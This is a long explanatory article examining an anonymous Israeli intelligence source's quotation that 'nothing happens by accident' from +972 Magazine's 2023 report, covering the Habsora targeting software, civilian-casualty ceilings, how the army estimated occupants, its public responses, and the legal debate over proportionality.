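# "Nothing happens by accident": an Israeli intelligence source on civilian deaths in Gaza

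## What did the source say, and where does the quotation come from?

On 30 November 2023, +972 Magazine published *A mass assassination factory*, an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham of Israel's bombing of the Gaza Strip. In it, an unnamed intelligence source said that "nothing happens by accident" and that when a small girl dies in her home, someone in the army has decided that her death is acceptable. The investigation also brought wide attention to Habsora ("the Gospel"), the Israeli army's AI-based software for proposing buildings and other fixed sites as targets. The source was not talking about AI, at least in the words that Abraham printed, but the quotation has since circulated as a statement about military AI. It bears on a dispute over whether errors by AI systems explain civilian deaths in Gaza.

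### The investigation and Habsora

+972 Magazine is a non-profit news site that Palestinian and Israeli journalists have run in English since 2010. Its Hebrew partner, Local Call, dates from 2014. The two share an organisation but have separate editorial teams, as +972's deputy editor, Ben Reiff, explained in its late 2025 podcast episode *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*. Abraham has written for both since 2019, at first mostly about the Israeli occupation of the West Bank, and later shared an Oscar as co-director of the documentary *No Other Land*. Abraham is open about having a side and says the investigations aim to expose war crimes. The 2023 report describes how a close friend of Abraham's, Ahmed Alnaouq, lost 21 relatives to an Israeli air strike that October.

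The report came out at the end of a week-long truce, the day before Israeli air strikes resumed. Nearly eight weeks earlier, on 7 October, Hamas and other Palestinian militants had attacked southern Israel, killing more than 840 civilians and 350 soldiers and security personnel, by Abraham's figures, and taking about 240 people to Gaza. Israel's offensive had since killed around 15,000 Palestinians. Gaza's Government Media Office, which answers to the Hamas government, counted 14,800 dead when the truce began, about 6,000 of them children, and Abraham noted that Israeli estimates were similar. The army estimated that it had killed between 1,000 and 3,000 militants. It said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, compared with 1,500 in the whole 11-day war of 2021.

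Abraham argued that three changes had probably helped make this campaign so deadly. The army was bombing many more sites that were not distinctly military, it accepted more civilian deaths per strike, and it had software that produced targets faster than people could. The sources' accounts sort the targets roughly into four kinds. Tactical targets are ordinary military targets, such as armed cells, rocket launchers and weapons stores. Underground targets are mostly tunnels, some of them beneath homes that may collapse when a bomb hits. Power targets (*matarot otzem* in Hebrew) are high-rises and public buildings such as universities and banks, which sources said the army struck to put pressure on Gaza's civilians and, through them, on Hamas. By the army's own figures, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it bombed in the first five days were power targets. The last kind is the family home of a suspected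 Hamas or Islamic Jihad operative, which the army destroys to kill that one resident.

Habsora sped up the army's targeting. On 2 November the army described it as a way to use automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace". Abraham's sources said that it processes more data than tens of thousands of intelligence officers could, and that its recommendations include the private homes of suspected operatives. A person reviews each target before an attack but, according to a former officer, "need not spend a lot of time" on it. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that the army's AI-based targets division produced 100 new targets a day in the 2021 war, whereas the army had once produced 50 a year in Gaza. According to later reporting in the NZ Herald, the army turned to Habsora when the bank of targets it had compiled over the years ran low.

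How the software works is much less clear. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, calls it unlikely that even the Israeli army had an AI as sophisticated and autonomous as the one described in the news. Habsora was also not the army's first such tool. IEMed (2025), the yearbook of a Mediterranean policy institute, dates the first combat use of Fire Factory, a system for planning air strikes quickly, to 2021. Lavender, reported in April 2024, is a separate system that lists suspected militants rather than buildings.

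### The six sentences

The quotation appears near the top of the report. Just before it, another source says the army went from accepting dozens of civilian deaths in an attack on a senior official to accepting hundreds.

The source illustrated the general claim that "nothing happens by accident" with an example. "When a 3-year-old girl is killed in a home in Gaza", the source went on, "it's because someone in the army decided it wasn't a big deal". The source did not name the girl or give a date, place or strike. Much further down, Abraham mentions a real three-year-old, the journalist Salam Mema's child Sham, who was still missing under the rubble of their home, but nothing ties Sham to the quotation. The source also did not identify the "someone in the army", who could be an intelligence officer, a commander or whoever set the rules.

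In the same sentence, the source says that whoever made the decision saw the girl's death as "a price worth paying in order to hit [another] target". The square brackets show that the editors added "another". The word is slightly awkward because it can suggest that the girl was a target too, when the source means that the army was aiming at something or someone else and accepted that she would die. The two halves of the sentence also differ in tone. "Wasn't a big deal" describes indifference, while "a price" implies that someone weighed her death, even if they accepted it far too easily.

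The source then says, "We are not Hamas. These are not random rockets." A whistleblower could mean this as an accusation, since an army that knows what its bombs will do has less excuse than a crew firing rockets blind. An officer proud of the work could say the same words to boast about precision. The source may have meant both. Abraham has said on +972 Magazine's podcast that the soldiers who agree to talk range from those who feel guilty to those who see nothing wrong with what they do and are happy to describe it. He has not said where this source stood.

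"Everything is intentional" is the sentence most easily quoted out of context. Alone, it can mean that the army set out to kill the child, but after the clause about the price, it more naturally means that the army foresaw her death and went ahead. The last sentence is the basis for all the others: "We know exactly how much collateral damage there is in every home." Collateral damage is the military term for civilians killed or injured, and civilian property destroyed, in an attack aimed at something else. The source's claim is stronger than Abraham's summary of what the sources said, which was that the army has files on the vast majority of potential targets and knows roughly how many deaths are likely.

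The source does not mention Habsora or any other software in the six sentences. Abraham introduces Habsora in the next paragraph as "another reason," besides the decisions the source described, for the large number of targets and the harm to civilians. Later in the report, Abraham links the two, writing that automated systems help officers with tasks that include calculating potential casualties. But the source of the quotation does not make that connection in print.

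### Who spoke, and what the censor checked

Abraham interviewed seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community, all anonymous, including people from military intelligence and the air force. The report attributes the quotation only to "another source", meaning someone other than the person quoted just before, and doesn't give the speaker's rank, unit or dates of service. In an interview the next day, Democracy Now!'s *Mass Assassination Factory*, Abraham said that all seven had taken part in bombing campaigns against Gaza, whether in the current war or in those of 2014, 2021 and 2022. The speaker may therefore not have served in the 2023 war. The present tense of "we know" suggests someone still serving, though former soldiers also say "we" about their old army.

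The gap matters because Abraham argues that the rules changed after 7 October. Someone on duty in November 2023 would be describing the new rules, but a veteran of 2014 or 2021 would be describing the old, tighter ones, and the remark would then be evidence that the army had been making this kind of decision for years.

According to the podcast, Abraham requires at least three sources, and often four or five, for a claim that rests on testimony alone. Five sources supported the quotation's main factual claim, that the army writes down an expected number of civilian deaths. The rest is harder to check in this way. The remark that an officer thought a death "wasn't a big deal" is one person's judgement about what someone else was thinking. Abraham has also said that interviews can last four to six hours and that most of the material is never published, so the six sentences are a journalist's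 selection from a conversation that readers cannot see.

On Democracy Now! Abraham cautioned that "my knowledge is partial" and that the military had vetted everything in the report. Israeli law requires news outlets to submit any article with new information on security matters to the military censor before publication. Abraham and Reiff said on the podcast that an officer goes through the text by phone, paragraph by paragraph, and dictates what to delete, with nothing in writing. The censor can also bar an article, and outlets are not allowed to tell readers whether or where the censor made cuts.

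The army's vetting of the quotation is not evidence that the source was right or that the army agreed. A security censor's job is to protect secrets, so the censor has no reason to delete a false statement that reveals none. But the censor may have removed words next to the quotation, or details about the speaker, and the editors would not have been allowed to say so. Abraham says that the team drops a story when the cuts leave it untrue to what they know, which is some reassurance, though readers have only Abraham's word for it.

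### Hebrew, Arabic and altered copies

The source presumably spoke Hebrew, which would make the English quotation a translation. Local Call's headline for the report was that the army approved bombing even when it knew that whole families might die. A search for the Hebrew text of the quotation found nothing, so it is unclear whether "wasn't a big deal" closely renders an equally offhand Hebrew phrase or whether the translator chose the tone.

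The Arabic version does not settle what the source said. Walid Habbas translated the report for MADAR, a Palestinian centre for Israeli studies, as *من خلال القصف الجوي بلا قيود واستخدام نظام الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2023). In this version, someone in the army decided that "killing civilians is something that can be done", which refers to civilians in general instead of one girl, and to permission instead of indifference. The difference might be a clue to the source's words if Habbas had worked from the Hebrew, but the translation probably comes from the English. It keeps the bracketed "[another]", and in one place it turns power targets into *electricity* targets, an easy mistake to make from the English word "power" but not from the Hebrew *otzem*, which means might. Habbas also inserted a bracket describing the speaker as an Israeli military source with experience of this kind of bombing. The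 English does not say that about this speaker in particular, so the insertion does not help identify the speaker.

English copies changed the passage mostly by leaving things out. Longreads' *A Mass Assassination Factory* (2023) reproduced all six sentences accurately and continued into the Habsora paragraph, as the original does, which makes it easy to join the two. On Democracy Now!, the presenter, Amy Goodman, read the quotation without the sentences about Hamas and random rockets, which can sound like a defence of the army. Abraham then paraphrased the anonymous source's example on air as a general statement about any child killed in Gaza, and the programme's web summary printed a version of the paraphrase as Abraham's own words.

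A social media post went further, crediting the words to "an engineer", a label Abraham did not give the speaker. It cut the quotation before the clause about a price worth paying and immediately followed it with a line about an AI that produces 100 targets a day. The shortened quotation no longer mentions another target or any weighing, and describes only an army that does not care. The added references to an engineer and an AI make the speaker seem to be someone who built the software.

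Headlines had a similar effect. The BDS Movement, which campaigns for a boycott of Israel, called its summary *Everything is intentional* and paired those words in the headline with a "factory" of mass murder. The factory comparison came from a former intelligence officer talking about Habsora, and Abraham does not say whether that officer was also the source of the quotation. The site Noon Post reprinted Habbas's translation on 2 December as *الجيش الإسرائيلي يستعين بالـ AI لتنفيذ مجازر جماعية* (2023), which means that the Israeli army is using AI to carry out massacres. Even 4S's *The Algorithmically Accelerated Killing Machine*, from a scholarly society for the social study of science, presents the investigation as a story about Habsora. People who study military AI noticed the investigation because of Habsora, but Abraham had listed AI as the last of three causes, after the wider choice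 of targets and the looser limits on civilian deaths.

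## Did the army know in advance how many civilians would die?

The quotation ends by claiming that the army knows "exactly" how much collateral damage there is in every home. This implies that the army estimated civilian deaths before it bombed a house, and that the estimate was right. There is little reason to doubt that the estimates existed, since soldiers had described them well before the 2023 war. Their accuracy is much harder to defend, because in 2023 the army often estimated who was in a building from old population records and phone signals, without visually checking.

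### The number in the target file

Five sources described to Abraham an expected number of deaths, which the army lists under "collateral damage" in its file on a home it might strike. Intelligence units calculate this number in advance, according to Abraham's 2023 report, and shortly before a strike they also know roughly how many civilians are certain to die.

The army compares this number with a civilian-death ceiling, the highest expected number of civilian deaths at which a strike may go ahead under a general directive. One source gave the example of a directive called "Collateral Damage 5". While it is in force, the army may attack any home whose file lists five or fewer expected civilian deaths. If the army raises the ceiling to 20, it may also attack a home with six expected deaths, even if nothing else has changed.

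Under such a directive, the "someone in the army" who accepted a girl's death may never have heard of her, because whoever sets the ceiling accepts a number of deaths per home without knowing whose homes they will be. The officer who approves a particular strike may have little left to decide about the family. A security official who had attacked targets in earlier operations told Abraham that at that time a house marked Collateral Damage 5 "would not always be approved", and that the army approved it only if a senior Hamas commander was known to live there. The official believed that the army could now mark the home of any Hamas operative, whatever their rank, but prefaced this with "to my understanding", so it is weaker evidence than what the official said about their own service.

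In August 2022, Abraham had already written about how many civilian deaths the army permitted. In +972 Magazine's *We killed a little boy, but it was within the rules*, former members of the Intelligence Corps said their superiors had told them how many non-combatants the army was allowed to kill. One of them, whom Abraham calls Dana, had the job of confirming that a missile had hit the right person. A drone was following a Hamas operative who was hiding rockets, and the soldiers saw that his son, who was five or six, was with him. Dana could not fully identify the man and asked her commander, a lieutenant colonel, not to confirm the strike. He answered "I don't care" and confirmed it. The man was the right target, and the missile killed him and his son. The commanders said this complied with the rules. Dana still does not know why the limit was set where it was.

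Dana left the Intelligence Corps in 2011, long before anyone reported on Habsora. Her story closely resembles the example in the 2023 quotation: the army knew that a small child would probably die but went ahead because it wanted to hit someone else. In this case the army could be exact about the child because soldiers were watching him on a screen.

The Guardian published a similar account of target files in December 2023, but it drew partly on +972's reporting, so the two are not fully independent. The Guardian reported that each target had a score for the number of civilians likely to die, and that an algorithm used a green, yellow or red signal to indicate how many civilians remained in a building. That signal may be enough for an officer who has to decide quickly, but it does not give the number of civilians inside.

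### Higher ceilings after 7 October

The army's tolerance for civilian deaths had changed before. In 2002 a one-ton bomb killed Salah Shehade, the head of Hamas's military wing, along with his wife, his 14-year-old daughter and 14 other civilians, 11 of them children. After the outcry in Israel and abroad, the army used a quarter-ton bomb the next year on a house where Hamas's top commanders were meeting. It feared the bomb was too small, and the commanders escaped.

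The most detailed evidence of what changed in 2023 comes from a New York Times investigation published on 26 December 2024. According to Nukta, a Pakistani news site, the paper interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including more than 25 who had helped select targets. Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* summarises the investigation's finding that, immediately after the Hamas attack, the military let mid-ranking officers strike a wide range of targets even if up to 20 civilians might die. Officers could therefore attack an ordinary militant at home, among relatives and neighbours.

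The Jerusalem Post's summary overstates the contrast with earlier wars when it says the army then attacked such militants only when they were alone outside. Dana's commander accepted a child's death in or before 2011, and Abraham notes that 606 Palestinians died in 2014 in families whose homes the army bombed, about a quarter of that war's civilian deaths. In 2023, the army began to accept more civilian deaths, allow strikes on more junior targets, and let officers lower in the chain of command approve them.

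An order of 8 October also set a daily limit, allowing strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total, according to Common Dreams, an American news site that covered the investigation. Country News, an Australian outlet, reported that the military also removed its cap on the daily total. Without that cap, a limit of 20 civilians per strike does not restrict the total. A hundred strikes at that limit could put 2,000 civilians at risk without any officer breaking the rule.

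+972's April 2024 investigation of Lavender, which the AI Incident Database reprints, gives similar figures. Citing that investigation, Fortune (2024) reported that the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant and authorised more than 100 for a single commander. Some of the same soldiers may have spoken to both newsrooms, but the Times had many more interviews, and the army did not deny the main point. The Forward reported that the army told the Times it had changed its rules of engagement, but insisted that its methods were lawful. Adam Raz, an Israeli historian, also wrote in April 2026 that mid-ranking officers could accept twenty or more deaths.

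The ceiling of 20 was a maximum, and many files must have listed fewer expected deaths. But deaths on that scale did become common. The Times used data from Airwars, a conflict monitor in London. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*, a notice named after the Times article, reports 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people. These deaths were counted afterwards, so although they fit the looser rules, they cannot show what number an officer had seen in any particular file.

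Even the best-known cases are uncertain. Raz gives two conflicting figures, 300 and 100, for the Israeli strike that killed Ayman Nofal, a senior Hamas commander, in October 2023. The higher figure fits the account of Abraham's sources, who said the command knowingly approved killing hundreds of civilians to reach one top commander. The lower is closer to the Times report that the high command on a few occasions approved strikes it knew would endanger as many as 100 civilians. On either figure, the army expected a massacre and accepted it. But if nobody outside the army can say whether the number was 100 or 300, the case is poor support for the claim that the army knew exactly how many civilians would die.

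### How the army counted the people in a home

In earlier attacks on high-rises and other power targets, the army emptied the building first, so it did not need to estimate who was inside. Over two or three hours, soldiers phoned the residents, fired warning missiles and checked by drone that people were leaving. A source who knew these attacks well told Abraham that planners assumed the number of civilians harmed "would always be zero".

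That estimate of zero held only if the building was evacuated first. Abraham found at least two cases in the first weeks of the war in which the army brought down a residential high-rise without warning, and he assumes that these were power targets. If planners were still using the old files, the zeros in them did not apply to such strikes. Warnings also became rarer for other buildings. Omer Tishler, the air force's chief of staff, said that small warning shots at roofs were no longer used "where there is an enemy". One Islamic Jihad commander had survived an attempt on his life in 2014 after warnings meant to protect civilians. The Forward, citing the Times investigation, reported that the strike that killed him in this war came without warning and also killed 20 members of his extended family, including a baby.

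The Lavender investigation describes how software estimated the number of people in a family home. It took the number who had lived there before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood's residents who seemed to have left. If half had left, a house with ten residents was counted as having five. Sources said the army had watched houses to check such figures in earlier operations, but now skipped this to save time. Nukta reported that the Times found much the same thing and called the method a "crude statistical model".

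Some of the data behind such estimates may have become public by mistake. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch (2024) found what appeared to be operational data in the source code of the army's evacuation website. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks and listed each block's population, civilian movements, number of attacks and the surnames of its largest extended families. It matched the position of Israeli troops in mid-November 2023. Human Rights Watch could not confirm what the army had used the data for. However, it resembled a map that officers had shown to journalists in October 2023, which had 620 coloured sections and was based on the locations of more than a million mobile phones. Officers said they used the map to decide what they could do in an area and with which weapons.

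An army can use such data to estimate roughly how empty a district is, but not to find out who is in one house. Gaza had about 2.3 million people, so a block held around 3,700 on average. If three-quarters of them had left, some houses would be empty and others full, so even an accurate average for the block could be wrong for nearly every house in it. Israel had also cut Gaza's power lines, phones were running out of charge, and the bombing had damaged the network, so people whose phones were dead could appear to have left. Human Rights Watch warned that commanders could wrongly conclude from this that few civilians remained.

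Small children are especially easy to miss because they don't carry phones. Even among the whole population, Gaza had fewer than one active mobile subscription for every two people before the war, or just over a million in total. The population figures on the website were consistent with census data that was ten years old, which would not include young children. The army may well have had better records elsewhere, but nothing in this material suggests that it could know exactly how many children were in a given home.

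The war also kept displacing people. On 13 October the army told 1.1 million residents of northern Gaza to go south, where many crowded into other people's homes. On 31 October Israel bombed the Al-Mohandseen building, an eight-storey residential block in the Nuseirat refugee camp, without warning. The building was in the supposed safe zone and was sheltering displaced people. Rescuers reportedly recovered between 30 and 45 bodies on the first day, and journalists put the death toll at more than 150. Abraham does not say how many deaths the army had expected, but a list of pre-war residents would have left out the displaced people sheltering there.

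An invented example shows how a strike can be both deliberate and mistaken. Twenty people lived in a house before the war. The software assumes that 75% of them have left, so the target file lists five expected civilian deaths. Five residents have indeed stayed, but ten displaced relatives have moved in with them. An officer approves the strike under Collateral Damage 5, the directive that allows up to five expected civilian deaths, and all 15 people in the house die. The army accepted five of those deaths on purpose and caused the other ten because it had miscounted, since the correct number would have put the house over the limit.

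If the ceiling had been 20, the miscount would have made no difference, because a file that listed 15 would also have passed. Better counting protects people only when the ceiling is low enough for an accurate count to stop the strike. The example also shows that "exactly" overstates what the army knew. If a three-year-old girl was one of the five who stayed, the source's description fits, because the army expected people like her to die and went ahead. If she had arrived with her relatives, the army had not counted her, but it had still chosen to bomb an occupied home based on a rough estimate.

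The November 2023 report itself contains evidence against the source's "exactly". Another source told Abraham that the army sometimes fired on the basis of "a wide cellular pinpointing of where the target is", killing civilians, and that it often did this to save the work of finding a more precise location. If the army does not know which building its target is in, it cannot look up the expected deaths in that building's file. It could add up estimates for every building in the area, but those would have all the problems described above. The strike on Nofal may be an example. According to the Lavender investigation, the army had only an imprecise location for him when it authorised about 300 civilian deaths.

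Sometimes the target was not there. A strike on an apartment building in Gaza City's Sheikh Radwan neighbourhood on 10 October killed 40 people, most of them women and children. Amnesty International found that a Hamas member lived on an upper floor but was out at the time. The army could not have learned from even a perfect count of the civilians that the strike would kill them without killing its target.

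The army could have tested its estimates by comparing them with the number of people who died. After a strike, soldiers in Dana's unit listened to the phone calls of bereaved relatives, mainly to make sure that the army had killed the right person. On one call, Dana heard a woman say that the child was dead. In the 2023 war, according to the Lavender investigation, the army stopped checking the results of strikes on junior militants, and sources did not know how many civilians each strike had killed. Without such checks, officers had little basis for calling the estimates exact.

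### Did Habsora produce the number?

Abraham writes that automated systems "like Habsora" made decisions much easier for intelligence officers, partly by calculating potential casualties. But Raz says that Habsora generated only coordinates and a probability score, which would mean that the expected number of deaths came from somewhere else.

Both may be right. The phrase "like Habsora" could include other software, and some writers use the name Habsora for several systems at once. Human Rights Watch treats Habsora and the evacuation monitor as separate tools, and the population and movement data it found belongs with the monitor. The NZ Herald describes Habsora as machine-learning software built on hundreds of predictive algorithms. One of those could have estimated civilian deaths, but the description does not establish that any did.

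Software probably did produce many of the numbers in 2023, but it was probably a different program from the one that proposed the targets. It need not have been very advanced, because multiplying the number of listed residents by a percentage does not take AI, although working out the percentage from a million phones might. Dana's account shows that the army did not need such software to set limits on civilian deaths either. An intelligence official quoted in the NZ Herald said that an officer must sign off on any recommendation from the army's big-data systems. If that officer read the target file, they saw the expected number of deaths before the bomb fell, but could not tell from the number alone whether anyone had checked the house.

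## How did the Israeli army respond?

The army has said publicly that it estimates civilian deaths before it bombs. It disputes that the deaths it accepts are excessive and that software chooses its targets. It does not mention the source's remark about the three-year-old girl in any of these statements.

### November 2023

The army's first statement came four weeks before Abraham's report and promoted Habsora. On 2 November 2023 a senior intelligence official said that the system helped to create targets for precise strikes, with "great damage to the enemy and minimal damage to non-combatants". According to Business Insider, the official also said that the army did not compromise on the quality of its intelligence. The army credited Habsora with helping it to bomb 12,000 targets, in a release that the NZ Herald says came with dramatic music and a video of exploding buildings. OPB's *Israel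 is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) noted from the same announcement that a human analyst decides whether to pass on each recommendation.

The official did not say how many deaths count as "minimal". If an army's aim is to kill a man in his living room, it can do as little harm as that aim allows and still kill his family. The official also said that Hamas operatives were not immune "no matter where they hide", which suggests that the army was willing to strike them among civilians.

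In a reply printed in the report, the army's spokesperson told Abraham that the army "attacks military targets and does not attack civilians". The spokesperson said that Hamas uses civilians as human shields and fights from hospitals, mosques, schools and UN buildings. Abraham's sources partly agreed, saying that Hamas often endangers civilians on purpose and tries to stop them from leaving.

This reply does not contradict the quotation. When soldiers say they attack something, they mean they aim at it, and the source had said the army was aiming at something other than the girl.

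Abraham also asked about particular strikes, but the spokesperson did not address them and instead said the army had warned people through more than 25,000 live phone conversations and millions of recorded calls, text messages and leaflets. People at or near a target got individual calls "when the circumstances allowed it". Such calls are seldom possible when the army wants to kill someone at home, because they would warn that person too.

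### The Hagari remark

Abraham's report quoted the army's chief spokesman, Daniel Hagari, as saying on 9 October 2023 that "the emphasis is on damage and not on accuracy". Other news outlets also used the quote. On 25 December, the army denied that Hagari had ever said this in Hebrew or English (IDF 2023).

According to the army, Hagari told Israeli military correspondents on 10 October that in "balancing accuracy" and "the scope of damage", the army was "focusing on maximum damage". The army said that by accuracy Hagari meant being selective about which Hamas targets to hit, and that "exactness" would be a better translation of the Hebrew word, *diyuk*. It said the damage he meant was to Hamas's military apparatus, not to Gaza as a whole.

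If the army is right about the wording, Hagari did not say that the army was indifferent to where its bombs fell. But the explanation of "accuracy" is the army's own interpretation, added more than two months later. In it, the army acknowledges that it had stopped choosing particular Hamas targets and started hitting as many as possible. Tishler, the air force's chief of staff, had similarly told reporters that every attack had a legitimate military target, but that the air force was hitting entire neighbourhoods "on a large scale and not in a surgical manner". Critics can therefore object to the wider bombing without relying on the disputed sentence. Neither version of the remark shows how many civilian deaths the army would accept in a strike.

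### Statements from 2024 to 2026

In 2024 the Guardian asked the army about Lavender, the separate system that lists suspected militants. The army's reply did not address the 2023 quotation, but it confirms the quotation's main factual premise. The army said its procedures require an individual assessment of the expected military advantage and collateral damage for each target. It said it does not strike when the expected harm is excessive, and it "outright rejects" the claim that it had any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes. It did not say whether it had set a limit on civilian deaths.

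The army gives its fullest account of Habsora on a web page published on 18 June 2024 and last updated on 19 October 2026 (IDF, 2024). The army calls it "completely false" that Habsora and Lavender select targets autonomously or that it uses them to strike unlawfully. It says that an analyst must independently examine the basis for anything Habsora suggests, and that an authorised intelligence officer must approve the result before an operational commander decides whether to strike.

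The army adds that it assesses civilian harm for each specific strike, "not categorically". This is hard to reconcile with the source who described Collateral Damage 5 as permission to act on every file within the limit. The army could answer that the directive only sets a maximum, and that a commander must still weigh each strike below it. The two accounts could also both be true if officers skipped steps, because the army is describing what its procedures require and the sources are describing what officers did.

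In December 2024, the army sent the New York Times a 700-word statement in response to a summary of the newspaper's findings. The army acknowledged that it had changed its rules of engagement and called the war "unprecedented", citing the scale of the Hamas attack, the militants hiding among civilians and the tunnels. It did not address the newspaper's questions about how it estimated the number of people in a building.

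The army had told the Guardian that its legal policy "did not change during the course of the war". The two statements are compatible because the earlier one was about who counts as a lawful target, while rules of engagement are an army's own orders on when soldiers may use force. These orders can be stricter than the law, so an army can loosen them and still act lawfully. That month the army also told the Washington Post, whose investigation the NZ Herald reprinted, that its AI tools had if anything "minimised collateral damage". The article gives no figures from the army to support this.

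### What the law asks

Michael Schmitt, a law professor at the US Military Academy at West Point, sets out three rules of targeting in the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024). Armies may attack only military objectives and people who are fighting or belong to an armed group. They must take feasible precautions to reduce harm to civilians. The third rule, proportionality, forbids attacks in which the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the anticipated "concrete and direct" military advantage.

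No treaty sets the number of civilian deaths that counts as "excessive". Lawyers ask whether a reasonable commander, with the information available before the strike, could have judged the expected harm acceptable. Because the test depends on expected harm, a commander who expected ten civilian deaths for a trivial gain broke the rule even if the bomb failed to explode. If the commander had checked a house carefully and expected no civilians there, the strike may have been lawful even though it killed ten.

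A commander cannot apply the proportionality rule without an estimate of expected deaths, so the presence of one in a target file is not in itself evidence of a crime. Schmitt says that Habsora does not supply this estimate and that planners deal with proportionality later.

### Intending a death and accepting it

The source's "Everything is intentional" blurs the distinction between intending a death and merely foreseeing and accepting it, which matters in both law and ethics. Suppose the army bombs a house to kill a girl's father. If she is at a neighbour's, the strike still succeeds. If she is at home and dies, the army foresaw her death and accepted it, but her death was neither the aim nor a means to it. Now suppose the army bombs the house so that her death will frighten other families. The plan fails if she survives, so the army intends her death.

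Armies must never deliberately kill a civilian who is taking no part in the fighting. They may accept a death they foresee only if the expected harm is not excessive and they have taken feasible precautions. The source called the girl's death "a price", which implies that the army foresaw and accepted it.

Power targets are a harder case because several of Abraham's sources understood that the real purpose of those attacks was to harm civilians, which would make the harm intended. Planners used to assume the buildings would be empty, so they intended to cause fear and destruction rather than deaths. The army says it had military reasons for these attacks as well.

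Omar Yousef Shehabi and Asaf Lubin, two legal scholars who worked on opposite sides of the 2013 Israeli-Palestinian negotiations, quote the source in the Lieber Institute's *Algorithms of War* (2024). They use the quote to illustrate decisions that may be "grossly reckless or intentional conduct" rather than mistakes. They are right that the source is not describing a mistake, but an officer could also foresee a death, weigh it honestly against an important target and act within the law. Whether the decisions the source had seen were lawful depends on who the target was, which the source did not say.

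### The case for and against the practice

The best legal defence starts with the army's position that a member of Hamas's military wing is a lawful target whatever he is doing at the time. One of Abraham's sources objected that attacking members at home was like militants bombing soldiers' family homes when the soldiers sleep there at the weekend. The comparison has moral force, but under the same rule a soldier asleep at home is also a lawful target. His family is not, and their expected deaths count in the proportionality assessment.

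Defenders can also argue that the military advantage had grown. A senior officer told the Times that on 7 October the leadership believed Israel faced an existential threat. If the aim is to dismantle Hamas altogether, even a junior fighter's death contributes to it. On this view, the ceilings restrained the army more than the law required, and officials described the daily limit on endangered civilians as a precaution.

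The case against the practice is that the limits on expected civilian deaths were far too high for the people the army was trying to kill. The rule of proportionality weighs civilian harm against the military advantage expected from an attack, and killing one low-ranking militant at home usually brings little advantage. A security official told Abraham that many of the Hamas members whose homes the army could now bomb "don't really matter for anything". It is hard to see how killing such a man could justify up to 20 expected civilian deaths, especially if he was not fighting and the army could have waited until he was alone.

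A ceiling can also replace judgement if officers treat every file below it as approved, without asking whether the target is worth the lives that would be lost. Schmitt raised a related worry with the Times, that mid-ranking officers might read the daily limit as a quota they had to reach. From November 2023 the army halved the ceiling for low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat. It may have judged that the danger had eased, but the cut also came amid a global outcry, and critics can fairly ask why the higher number had ever been proportionate.

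The army may also have broken the rule on precautions. The Times found that it sometimes dropped one-ton bombs when smaller ones would have been enough. From November 2023, American special operations officers repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts that the army's method of estimating civilian harm was badly inaccurate. The army stresses that commanders must be judged on what they knew before a strike. That includes what they had been told about their own estimates, and such warnings make it harder to argue that relying on an unchecked figure was reasonable.

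Much of the published legal defence concerns the software rather than the limits on civilian deaths. In the Lieber Institute's *Beyond the Headlines* (2024), Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the army, and three colleagues argue that claims of an AI "mass assassination" factory rest on misunderstandings, because commanders can disregard Habsora's recommendations. They also warn that people under pressure tend to trust such recommendations too much. Mimran told the Washington Post that in 2014 the army accepted one civilian death for a high-level militant. The Times reports somewhat looser limits in earlier wars, but by either account the change after 7 October was large.

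Lawyers also disagree about whether officers had time to take precautions. Klaudia Klonowska surveys the argument in the Lieber Institute's *AI-Based Targeting in Gaza* (2024). Mimran and Gal Dahan reply to critics that the software is only a first step and operational, legal and intelligence authorities examine each target afterwards. Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey answer that officers with no time to "delve deep into the target" cannot take the precautions the law requires, with or without AI. The army had not disclosed how long its reviews took when Klonowska wrote, but the Washington Post later reported that vetting a recommendation took anywhere from three minutes to five hours.

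Schmitt finds nothing inherently unlawful in Habsora or Lavender, but says soldiers could misuse either. He acknowledges that he has no first-hand knowledge of how the army uses them, and calls +972's accounts, taken at face value, "exceptionally troubling". The critics have the stronger case on strikes against junior militants at home, because the army has never publicly explained why killing one of them justified so many civilian deaths. The army's defence is more plausible where the target was an important commander and the expected harm was low.

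### The dispute inside the army

By 2025 some of the army's officers were objecting to the number of civilian deaths. Ynetnews' *Gaza war exposes rifts within IDF over civilian casualties* describes a dispute between the air force and Southern Command, which runs the war in Gaza. The air force's commander, Tomer Bar, had begun personally approving every air strike, partly to reassure uneasy pilots. "Maybe you don't trust every person involved," he reportedly told them, "but you can trust me."

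Pilots increasingly found that a strike's death toll did not match the estimate they had received beforehand. Air force officials said they tried to find out why but did not get enough cooperation from other parts of the army. A senior air force officer maintained that all the targets were legitimate and questioned only the intelligence behind the strikes and what the army did with the results. Another air force source said that when similar incidents recur, it starts to look as if "perhaps this isn't just a mistake".

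These officers were talking about 2025, after Yaniv Asor had taken over Southern Command and brought what they saw as a more aggressive approach. Their complaints are therefore not direct evidence about the strikes of 2023, but they do show that the army was still giving its pilots estimates of civilian deaths and that some of its officers no longer trusted those estimates. The army replied that its branches worked "in full coordination" and routinely reviewed their operations. In the statement Ynetnews printed, it did not explain why the estimates were wrong.

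## Does the quotation show that the deaths were not AI errors?

The quotation is evidence against the idea that civilians in Gaza died only because of software errors. It does not rule out such errors, because an officer can knowingly accept a girl's death to kill a man whom the software has wrongly listed as a militant. In that case, her death results from both the officer's decision and the software's error.

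### Who blames the software?

According to the AI-error explanation, civilians died because an AI system malfunctioned or misidentified a target, not because people accepted their deaths. Few writers on Gaza claim this. *Data-driven deaths* (2025), an investigation by the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, linked the deaths of particular men to a high "suspicion score" from Israeli software. Brianna Rosen, a former US National Security Council official, told Responsible Statecraft, an American foreign-policy magazine, that "the doomsday scenario of killer algorithms is already unfolding in Gaza". Both claims could be true without any AI error, because a high score can be correct and an algorithm can help to kill many people while working as intended.

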